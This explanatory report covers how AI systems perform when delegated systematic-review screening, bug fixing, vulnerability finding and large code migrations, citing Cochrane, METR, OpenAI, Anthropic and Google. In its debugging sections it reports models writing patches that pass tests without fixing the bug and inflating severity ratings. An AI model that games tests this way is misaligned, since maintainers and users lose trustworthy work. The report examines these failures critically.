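Outside researchers can't easily repeat the otto-SR tests because the developers had not released the tool publicly as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. Independent evidence comes from other systems and is more mixed.

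*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews, with instructions designed to avoid missing relevant studies. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review and cut the reading by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 cut the reading by up to 99% but missed 11% to 23% of the eligible studies, so time saved alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

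Losses also build up from one stage to the next. Llama 3.1, the best of the three at reading full papers, kept 93% to 100% of the eligible studies at that stage. If a model keeps 90% at the first stage and 93% of those at the second, the review includes 84% of the studies it should.

*Streamlining systematic reviews with large language models* reports a more successful case. A language-model system left 78 articles for a person to read, including all 20 that reviewers had found by traditional methods. Screening took 25.5 hours, including the time to read those 78. Rayyan, an established screening program, also missed nothing when set cautiously, but it then excluded only about half of the articles, and screening took 81.3 hours. With only 20 studies to find, though, a system that finds them all could still have a true sensitivity as low as 86%.

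Data extraction seems harder to automate reliably. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, found that GPT-4o's average accuracy fell to 84.4% on one outside dataset. They adjusted their method and raised it to 96.3%, about as good as manual extraction. The first figure better indicates how such a tool would perform on a new subject, because the team made its adjustment after seeing the poor result. They concluded that the system could help a human reviewer extract text but could not yet replace people for extracting numbers, which a meta-analysis needs most.

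Searching may be the weakest stage. Clark and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed the use of generative AI in this work and concluded that the evidence did not support using it without human involvement. They saw a possible role for it in "most tasks other than searching", as quoted in a King's College London library guide. As with deep-research tools, later checks can't recover a study the search missed.

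### The checks Cochrane requires

Cochrane and three other organizations that publish systematic reviews allow authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the quality of the review. Their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* calls for human oversight and for full reporting of any AI that makes or suggests judgments. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, adds in *Right tool, right job* that authors remain responsible for the result.

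The RAISE guidance (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), whose latest version came out in March 2026, sets more detailed rules. It currently gives all tools based on language models the same overall recommendation, "proceed with mitigations". Review authors can follow this by either verifying the output or testing the tool within their own review. According to Cochrane, verification typically means that a person reads the entire output and corrects it where necessary. Testing requires evidence that the tool performs adequately on the review in question, for instance about as well as people do.

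Verification works well for extraction, because a person can compare each number with the paper it came from. It works badly for screening. To verify every decision in the earlier example, someone would have to read all 10,000 abstracts, and the model would save nothing. According to a summary of RAISE by Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, authors should therefore test screening tools within the review. (Nested Knowledge sells such a tool.)

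To show with 95% confidence that a model keeps at least 95% of relevant studies, reviewers must test it on 59 relevant studies, and it must keep them all. If 200 of 10,000 abstracts are relevant, reviewers would have to screen about 2,950 by hand to find 59. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 25 hours. Reading the 390 abstracts that the model keeps brings the total to about 28 hours, still only about a third of the time needed to read everything. In a review with just 20 relevant studies, this test is impossible, so reviewers would have to accept a weaker one or rely on results from similar reviews.

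RAISE is stricter about other stages. Reviewers may use AI agents that search for papers to explore a subject early on, but not for the formal search. Nested Knowledge's summary describes using language models to combine results across studies as "not acceptable", though a model may write code for the calculation if the authors document it. Language models still have a large role, since they can find the studies and supply the numbers, but someone else can rerun and check the pooling itself.

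Flemyng writes that there is no agreement on how accurate a tool must be to count as "good enough". She also lists claims that rest only on developers' own studies among the reasons to reject a tool, a warning that applies to otto-SR. Reviewers have also had trouble judging older software. In a 2022 survey cited by Tahmasebi and colleagues, 89% of respondents had used an automation tool for reviews, but many had given up on one, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well the tools performed.

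*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is the protocol for an ongoing Cochrane trial that compares AI tools with human-only work on both stages of screening and on data extraction. The trial covers roughly 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. It began with two tools, Nested Knowledge and Laser AI, chosen from 48 submissions, and the researchers can drop or add tools as results come in. Cochrane planned to have results in the latter part of 2026.

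Cochrane's rules for dropping a tool show roughly what it considers adequate. It drops a screening tool if the tool's measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The human researchers in the otto-SR study, with a sensitivity of 81.7%, would have narrowly passed the first rule and probably failed the second. Cochrane drops an extraction tool if it finds less than 92% of the data or makes major errors in more than 3% of items. Separating major errors from minor ones is sensible, because a simple accuracy score would count a rounding mistake the same as a hundredfold error in a trial's weight.

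### What scientists' use of ChatGPT can show

Most scientists who use a language model for reading don't follow a protocol or compare its answers with a key. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied this everyday use for OpenAI by analyzing more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a report on the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, puts reading and learning at 28% and writing and communication at 27%.

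On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required more expertise. This suggests that they supervise the model and pay more attention to harder work. The follow-up rate doesn't measure how often the model was right. A scientist might follow up because an answer was wrong, or because it was useful and raised another question. A scientist who didn't follow up may have received a correct answer, missed an error, checked the answer elsewhere or given up.

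The study could not measure the accuracy of the answers, because experts would have had to grade a sample of them against the papers they described. To protect the scientists' privacy, the researchers used software to sort the messages into categories and saw only the categories. They therefore also could not check by hand whether the software had sorted the messages correctly.

OpenAI was also studying its own product. Shan works there, Chatterji works there and at Duke University, and Liao is a paid contractor. The scientists had chosen to join the plan, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. These facts matter more for the accompanying survey than for the count of messages. In the survey, 251 participants estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) summarizes the journal *Nature*'s coverage of the study, in which Alex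 Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the estimate because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

However, about 45% of the survey's respondents said that time spent checking or correcting the model's answers limited its value to them. Google found something similar when it surveyed more than 600 scientists for its own study of AI use. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), those scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The paper also reports a substantial need to verify AI output and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

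## Debugging: code fixes that pass tests and fixes that maintainers accept

After changing the code, an agent can rerun the program to check whether a bug is gone, which web research doesn't allow. But a program's tests cover only what someone thought to test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers of three software projects would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for how often the same maintainers reject human-written fixes.

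### One bug, step by step

Django, a popular Python toolkit for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. A line break at the end of a name is invisible, so two different accounts could look identical. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the bug and its fix. An agent would work through it roughly like this:

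1. It reproduces the fault. A short script passes "maria" plus a line break to Django's username check, and the check accepts it.
2. It locates the responsible code by searching for the check. The file contains two versions, one for English letters only and one for all alphabets, and both use the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`.
3. It forms a hypothesis. In Python, the dollar sign matches the end of the text, but it also matches just before a final line break. That would explain why the name gets through.
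4. It changes the code, replacing each dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.
5. It runs the script again, along with Django's existing tests, to confirm that the check now rejects the bad name and still accepts ordinary ones.
6. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, revises its hypothesis and tries again.

A patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. If the agent corrects only one of the two versions, and the tests cover only that one, every test passes but half of the bug remains. The agent could also leave both patterns alone and add a check to the sign-up page. A test that fills in that page would pass, although an administrator could still create the same bad name by another route. Or the agent could fix the bug properly but rewrite the whole file, when the real fix changed one line in each version. No test would fail, but Django's maintainers would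 have to review and look after the extra code.

Faults in running systems are harder to diagnose this way. If an online shop slows down every evening, there may be no test that reproduces the slowdown, and the cause could be in the code, the database, the network or another company's service. An agent can search the logs quickly, but someone may have to change the live system and wait until the next evening to confirm a hypothesis. Restarting a server can also remove the symptom temporarily without fixing the cause. A supervisor should ask for the log entries or measurements behind a diagnosis before letting an agent act on it. The best-known debugging benchmarks don't cover this kind of work, because they use stored copies of code with tests attached.

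### A benchmark made of real bug reports

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the most widely cited of these benchmarks. Each problem pairs a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, such as a bug report, with the change that people made to resolve it. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second already passes and should continue to pass, which guards against fixes that break something else. A patch scores only if it passes every test.

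Many of the original problems were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability. The best models solved 40% to 52% of it in early 2025, according to METR, and 80.9% by February 2026.

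That month OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. In its audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests call a new function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails. In another, the issue describes one bug, but the tests also check the fixes for two more.

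The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the highest meaningful score.

OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. The projects are public, and AI companies train models on public code. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of the Django username problem, the model reproduced the fix, including the exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced a setting that the tests required but the issue did not specify.

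OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too. Software agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249.

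With 30% of tasks broken, a model that solved all the others would score 70%, so the leading model, at 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered requirements that the instructions left out. Incomplete fixes could also pass where the tests were too loose, which the engineers reported in 9.4% of all tasks.

Overly strict tests make models look worse than they are, and loose tests make them look better, so it's hard to tell from a score alone how often a model's fixes are usable. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is too large for faulty tasks alone to explain, but it doesn't mean a project could accept four out of five AI patches unread.

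### How maintainers judged the patches

METR compared the benchmark's results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

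Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also included 31 that had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches. These 31 covered 27 problems, and the maintainers considered a failed patch valid for only one problem. A failed test was therefore a fairly reliable sign of a bad patch, at least in these three projects, though OpenAI's audit suggests the tests were less reliable on the hardest problems.

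The maintainers worked in GitHub, as usual, and decided whether to accept each patch or request changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. The patches included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Reviewers evidently differ, or their standards change, so rejecting a patch doesn't prove that it's bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human fixes. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is 50%.

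On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the models' score on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, their acceptance rate was a third to a half of the test score.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could be from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A model with an unadjusted score of 34% could have an adjusted score as low as 43% or as high as 63%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes, since these were already part of their projects. That would make the human rate too high and the AI patches look worse by comparison.

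The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others solved it but broke other code. A third group worked but was badly written, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons patches fell short changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the bug properly. The number of acceptable patches hardly rose from 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many of Opus 4's patches now passed the tests and the maintainers objected only to how the code was written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code. GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models on code quality.

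Maintainers have reason to reject a patch over style, since they have to read and change the code for years afterwards. The maintainers in METR's study also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and METR recalculated the scores to count as acceptable any patch rated more than 80% of the way there. The new scores were again about half of the test scores, so the maintainers weren't mostly objecting to small details.

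METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. Projects normally expect a contributor to write a test that would catch the bug if it came back. However, the maintainers worked without the automated checks that usually run on a pull request, so they may have been more cautious than usual.

Delegation can save time even if maintainers reject half of the patches. Suppose a bug takes an hour to fix by hand, and briefing the agent and reviewing its patch take 15 minutes. If the maintainer rejects half of the patches and redoes that work from scratch, the average time per bug is 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, a saving of 15. If the maintainer rejects two-thirds, the worst case in METR's unadjusted figures, the saving falls to five minutes. A team that merges every patch that passes the tests saves more time at first, but an experienced reviewer would have rejected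 much of that code.

### Whether agents could do better with feedback

The main objection to the comparison is that the agents had only one attempt. Human contributors usually revise their patches after a maintainer comments on them, and the human fixes in the study had already been through that process. METR makes this point itself and does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches. It expects better instructions would solve many of the problems with code quality and project conventions.

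That seems likely for style, because an agent can rewrite a function in minutes once someone explains what is wrong with it. Revision therefore raises the share of patches that a project can accept, but it takes more of the maintainer's time, because they have to write the comment and then read the second version. Standing instructions that set out the project's conventions save some of this time.

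Feedback helps less when the supervisor misses mistakes. The maintainers in METR's study knew their projects well and were looking for faults, but a supervisor who doesn't know the code may see only that the tests pass, which is information the agent already has.

The models in METR's study are now more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that the share of fixes maintainers would accept was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that led the field when released, so it is not a sound basis for predicting how today's models would do.

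Newer models have had trouble with harder bugs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex security flaws in real software. They varied the instructions and let the model either make one attempt, revise its patch after feedback from an automated checker, or explore the code freely. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

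Both models had a low success rate under all of these conditions. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, like the agent that corrects only one of Django's two patterns. They also added checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause unfixed, and some patches subtly changed the program's behavior. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that models can be a powerful tool for such repairs if engineers who know the code supervise them closely, but that highly automated repair is more likely to do harm than good.

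The researchers chose complex flaws, so their results are not a fair guide to ordinary debugging. They also used a strict standard, and they work for 1Password, which sells security software. Still, the study makes it less likely that METR's result was due only to old models and single attempts.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Agents can also search code for bugs that nobody has reported. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the security flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to the Mythos model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger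 of what its models find.

In November the security company VulnCheck reviewed that ledger and counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The remaining entries were duplicates, withdrawn findings and flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported.

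Anthropic (2026) also publishes its own totals, which cover more of the process. These are the figures for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
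| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic counts 629 patches, while VulnCheck counts 217. Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted the flaws labelled "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, notes that the higher total includes the 217, and that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and ends its review by advertising its own products. The ledger label seems to miss some fixes, since VulnCheck itself had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic.

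The choice of count matters most for the trend. VulnCheck found that Anthropic had marked only 15 more flaws as fixed since September. But Anthropic's own total rose by 208 in about two months, from 421 in September, as recorded in VulnCheck's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026). By November they had patched 12% of a much larger number.

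VulnCheck also overstates the significance of the 1,654 duplicates by suggesting that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that Anthropic's own models found twice. Someone still had to notice the repetition, and Anthropic lowered its published totals after discovering that many findings it had already reported were the same bug.

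Even on the higher count, people are fixing flaws far more slowly than the models find them. While maintainers released those 208 patches, Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. People have to confirm that each one is real and new, decide how serious it is, and then write, review and release a fix. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It also says that nobody has yet had time to report many of the confirmed flaws.

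In October Anthropic opened a faster route called OSS Scanner. Projects that sign up receive reports directly from Anthropic's strongest models, without human review, according to *OSS Scanner* (2026). This removes the delay at Anthropic, but maintainers have to check which reports are right.

### What 45 reports meant for one project

One project that signed up, at the end of October, was curl, a data transfer program that billions of people use, mostly without knowing it. On November 5, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The scanner had rated one of the vulnerabilities as medium severity and the rest as low.

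On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts on the 45 reports. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner found something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities. This gap helps explain why people disagree about how accurate such tools are. Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. VulnCheck doubted the rate, partly because an early tally showed that curl had declined to classify 19 of 34 reports as vulnerabilities. Most of the reports described the code accurately but overstated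 how much the flaws mattered. The curl team had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the 11% figure somewhat.

The same problem appears in the ledger. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. An inflated rating wastes maintainers' time because they deal with serious flaws first.

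The reports included programs that demonstrated the fault, and often a proposed patch. On daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg praises the demonstrations in recent AI-assisted reports, because writing them used to be a difficult part of the reporter's work. A few of the scanner's patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open and nobody had looked at the 23 ordinary ones.

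These 45 reports were a small part of the total. Willison's *The pressure* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that security reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, at more than one a day, and that their quality was higher than ever. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of three other widely used projects, glibc, Vim and Node.js, described the same experience. In earlier years curl received many invented reports from AI users, which the maintainers could reject. Stenberg says these have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026. Correct reports take more work because someone has to act on them.

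Since October 26, curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that volunteers can help assess and fix the flaws. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, a risk Stenberg accepts because the flaws are minor. He has also said that curl may leave OSS Scanner if it keeps producing trivial findings. But the scanner found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, so ignoring its reports would be dangerous.

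Stenberg is much happier with Aisle, a security company whose engineers also use AI to examine curl. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with finding 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person. Stenberg describes the findings as accurate and "backed up by a team of skilled humans", and Aisle's staff have also written several dozen changes to curl. KIberschutz, a small scanning service run by the publisher of KIberblick, also checks each finding before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Its list is much shorter than Anthropic's and may contain easier bugs, but the higher share of fixes is what one would expect when the people who run the model also check its findings.

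## Rote engineering: code migrations at Google

In a code migration, unlike in debugging, engineers already know what to change, but they have to make the same kind of change in thousands of places, for instance to replace an old library or widen a number type. Google has published detailed accounts of using a language model for this work. In its best-documented case, the model drafted about three-quarters of the code changes, and the three developers in charge estimated that the system had halved the time they needed.

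### Why migrations suit delegation

Google's advertising software identifies users, merchants and campaigns by number. It stored many of these IDs in 32 bits, which cannot hold numbers above 2,147,483,647, and Google expected to run out of IDs. The solution was to store them in 64 bits.

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains the work with an imaginary toy shop. Changing the definition of a toy's ID from `int32` to `int64` takes one word, but other code relies on the old size. One line copies the ID into a 32-bit variable, and the compiler, which translates the code into a form the computer can run, now rejects it. Another line reads the ID's first bit, at position 31, to tell whether the toy dates from after 2024, but the first bit of a 64-bit number is at position 63. The compiler accepts this line, and a test that uses only small IDs may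 not reveal the mistake.

A person can state the goal of a code migration in a few sentences, and the codebase already contains plenty of examples of the finished result. Compilers and tests catch many errors before anyone reads the code. The work is also tedious enough that people want to hand it over. Google's developers once took about two years to migrate a single ID by hand, and the advertising code has dozens of ID types. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* that migrating them all by hand would take hundreds of engineering years.

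### The pipeline

Ziftci and colleagues' system runs every night until it finds nothing left to change:

1. It finds the places to change. A developer names an ID, and Kythe, Google's index of its own code, lists every line that refers to it, then the lines that refer to those, up to five steps away. Simple rules sort out which lines need changing, and a developer looks at any that the rules can't sort.
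2. It generates the edits. A version of Google's Gemini model, trained further on the company's code, receives the whole file, the suspect line numbers and a short instruction. The instruction also tells it to put large IDs in the tests. The model makes three attempts, and the system picks one of the successful ones at random.
3. It validates the result. The system rejects an attempt if the model returned no usable answer, changed only the spacing, or wrote code with invalid grammar. It then asks the model whether the change was necessary. Finally, it compiles the code and runs the tests. The cheapest checks come first, and a file that fails any of them goes to a developer.
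4. People review it. One of the three developers reads and corrects each change, then sends it to the team that owns the code for approval.
5. The owners roll it out. If many teams depend on an ID, they release the new code gradually and watch for problems.

The language model does the second step and one of the checks in the third. Conventional software and people do everything else.

### What the model did and what people did

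In twelve months the developers migrated 39 IDs through 595 code changes. The model wrote 214 of these (36%) alone and drafted another 229 (38%) that the developers then edited. The developers wrote the other 152 (26%) themselves.

Ziftci and colleagues also counted edited characters and attributed 69% of the 93,574 to the model. This method favors the model because it includes edits that developers later undid. Nikolov and colleagues report that in most cases a person had to revert at least some of the model's changes. The average change was only about 157 characters long, so typing was a small part of the work.

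The three developers estimated the 50% saving by comparing the project with their earlier manual migrations, and nobody timed the work. They had also given feedback on the tool while Google was building it, and Google had defined success beforehand as a saving of at least 50%. Some of the saving must come from the conventional parts of the system, because in the earlier migration developers had searched for IDs by text pattern, which returned many irrelevant lines, and had started every test by hand.

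Much of the manual work came from the model's limits at the time. Some files were too long for its context window, and it was poor at the programming language Dart, which was rare in its training data. Sometimes it only reformatted a file or added comments. Developers also had to deal with tests that were already failing before the migration. The system could not validate a change that relied on those tests, so a developer had to ask the team responsible to fix them first.

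People also still handled review and release. The three developers' changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. Two of the 39 IDs needed a gradual release, which the system did not speed up. Those two accounted for half of the edited characters.

Google used the same tools to move test files from JUnit 3, an outdated testing library, to JUnit 4. In three months it converted 5,359 files, and about 87% of the model's code went in unchanged. Reviewers were the bottleneck, so the team limited how many changes it sent them each week. A third migration replaced an old library for handling dates and times. Technical leads estimated a saving of 89% on small groups of related files, but larger groups, where one change forces many others, were still causing trouble when Nikolov and colleagues wrote their paper.

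### Whether ordinary scripts could have done it

Engineers were automating migrations long before language models. A script that applies a fixed rule takes little computing power, gives the same result every time and adds nothing the rule doesn't specify. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 38,156 code changes from Google's project to adapt its software to run on Arm processors as well as the older x86 type. Conventional automation generated 84% of the changes, but these contained only 14% of the changed lines. Many were tiny, such as adding the same line to the settings of one project after another.

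Google also automated the checks after release. A monitoring system gradually moves each program to Arm machines, compares its crashes and errors with those on the old machines, and moves it back if it does worse. On one release system the researchers examined, Google moved back fewer than 0.8% of programs in the final phase.

Scripts can't respond to an unexpected error, so Google built an agent to repair code that failed to compile or pass its tests on Arm. To evaluate it, Christopher and colleagues undid 245 past fixes and asked the agent to redo them. It succeeded on 30%. Newer models would probably do better than the 2025 model it used, but some of its successes may be wrong in ways the tests didn't catch.

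The ID migration falls between these extremes. A script could easily change `int` to `long` beside an ID's name. The model also replaced a function that generates random 32-bit numbers with its 64-bit counterpart, and updated an ID inside a database query stored as text. Developers write such code in so many ways that maintaining a rule for each would take a lot of work. Nikolov and colleagues judged scripts infeasible for the JUnit tests for the same reason, though they didn't run a comparison.

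The financial data company Bloomberg divides the work in a similar way. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes moving thousands of C++ projects to a new build system, the software that assembles a program from its parts. One group of 1,877 projects was so standardized that a script could convert them without a model. For less regular projects, a model reads the old build file and fills in a form, which is then converted into the new file using fixed templates. If a template is wrong, engineers can fix it for every project with a single correction.

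A model can also fail at a job that a simple tool would do perfectly. Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) describes a model that changed "break" to "continue" while moving a block of code from one file to another. In a loop, "break" means stop and "continue" means go on to the next round, so the program looped forever after an error and the system crashed. The company, sketch.dev, had reviewed the change, but flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle* quotes its explanation that the altered word was easy to miss in a large block of otherwise identical code. Cutting and pasting would have avoided the error, and an automatic comparison of the block before and after the move would have caught it.

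### Stripe's unattended agents

Stripe, a payments company, delegates a wider range of small jobs. *Minions*, Stripe's own two-part account from February 2026, describes agents that work unsupervised until they have something ready for review. An engineer usually starts one from a Slack conversation, and the agent reads the whole thread for context. A typical job is repairing a "flaky" test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. When Stripe's software detects one, it opens a ticket with a button that starts an agent.

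Each agent has its own development machine, with no access to customer data or live services, so its mistakes can do little damage. The model decides what to do in some steps, and these alternate with fixed steps, such as style checks, that ordinary code always carries out. When the agent submits its code, Stripe's servers run the relevant tests from a collection of over three million. If any fail and have no automatic fix, the agent gets one more attempt before the work goes back to the engineer. Stripe limits the attempts because it sees diminishing returns from further rounds. An engineer then reads the code and asks a colleague to review it.

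By that February, Stripe was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contained no human-written code. Stripe doesn't publish how many runs fail, so the success rate is unknown. It would be 81% if 1,300 successes came from 1,600 attempts, but only 22% if they came from 6,000. Stripe also doesn't give the size of the changes or the time spent reviewing them, and Port's *Inside the Software Factory* notes that Stripe hasn't disclosed how many engineers it has. The count may also understate the agents' usefulness, because it leaves out runs that an engineer finished by hand, which Stripe says are often a good starting point.

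### Companies grading their own work

Google, Stripe and Bloomberg all evaluated their own systems without a control group and chose what to publish. Bloomberg, for example, tried its approach in five areas and reports on the two that grew into full campaigns. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) place AI vendors' publications in their lowest tier of evidence and warn that people often mistake the volume of output for productivity.

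Google is moving its machine-learning models from TensorFlow, an older programming framework, to a newer one called JAX. In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared times for only two models, both of which experts had already migrated by hand. One took about 16 hours by hand and 2 with the AI system, including review and repairs. The other took 32 hours by hand and 5 with the system. On small open-source models, experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7 times.

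Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then cited a sixfold speedup in a keynote speech. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) wrote in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* that work that once took several months now takes a few weeks, although the two measured migrations had taken two and four working days by hand. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) called such figures "pretty impossible to fact-check". Google had also given the system two hand-migrated models as worked examples. If these were the models in the two measured migrations, the test was unusually easy.

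The lack of a control group weakens the claim of a 50% time saving much more than the claim that a model can do a large share of this work. Google's records of which changes the model drafted and which ones reviewers accepted are enough to establish the second claim, but measuring the time saved requires a comparison. Google could have run a trial fairly easily, because a migration consists of many similar pieces. It could have chosen at random which files the model edited and had developers record their time on both groups of files. Assigning whole IDs at random would have worked less well, because they ranged in size from 23 edited characters to 23,800.

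Michels and colleagues also conjecture that AI saves time on new code and that the benefit shrinks or reverses on mature codebases. Google's code is over 20 years old, so if AI really did halve the time migrations took there, that would be an exception to this pattern, possibly because a migration requires little understanding of why the old code is the way it is.

### What makes a task routine enough

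The best evidence on which tasks to delegate comes from Bloomberg, because one company ran two migrations with similar methods and got very different results. Alongside the C++ project, it changed how its Python programs are packaged, so that each one carries its own copies of the libraries it needs. These are the outcomes at least two months after the pipelines opened the pull requests:

| Outcome | C++ build files | Python packaging |
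|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

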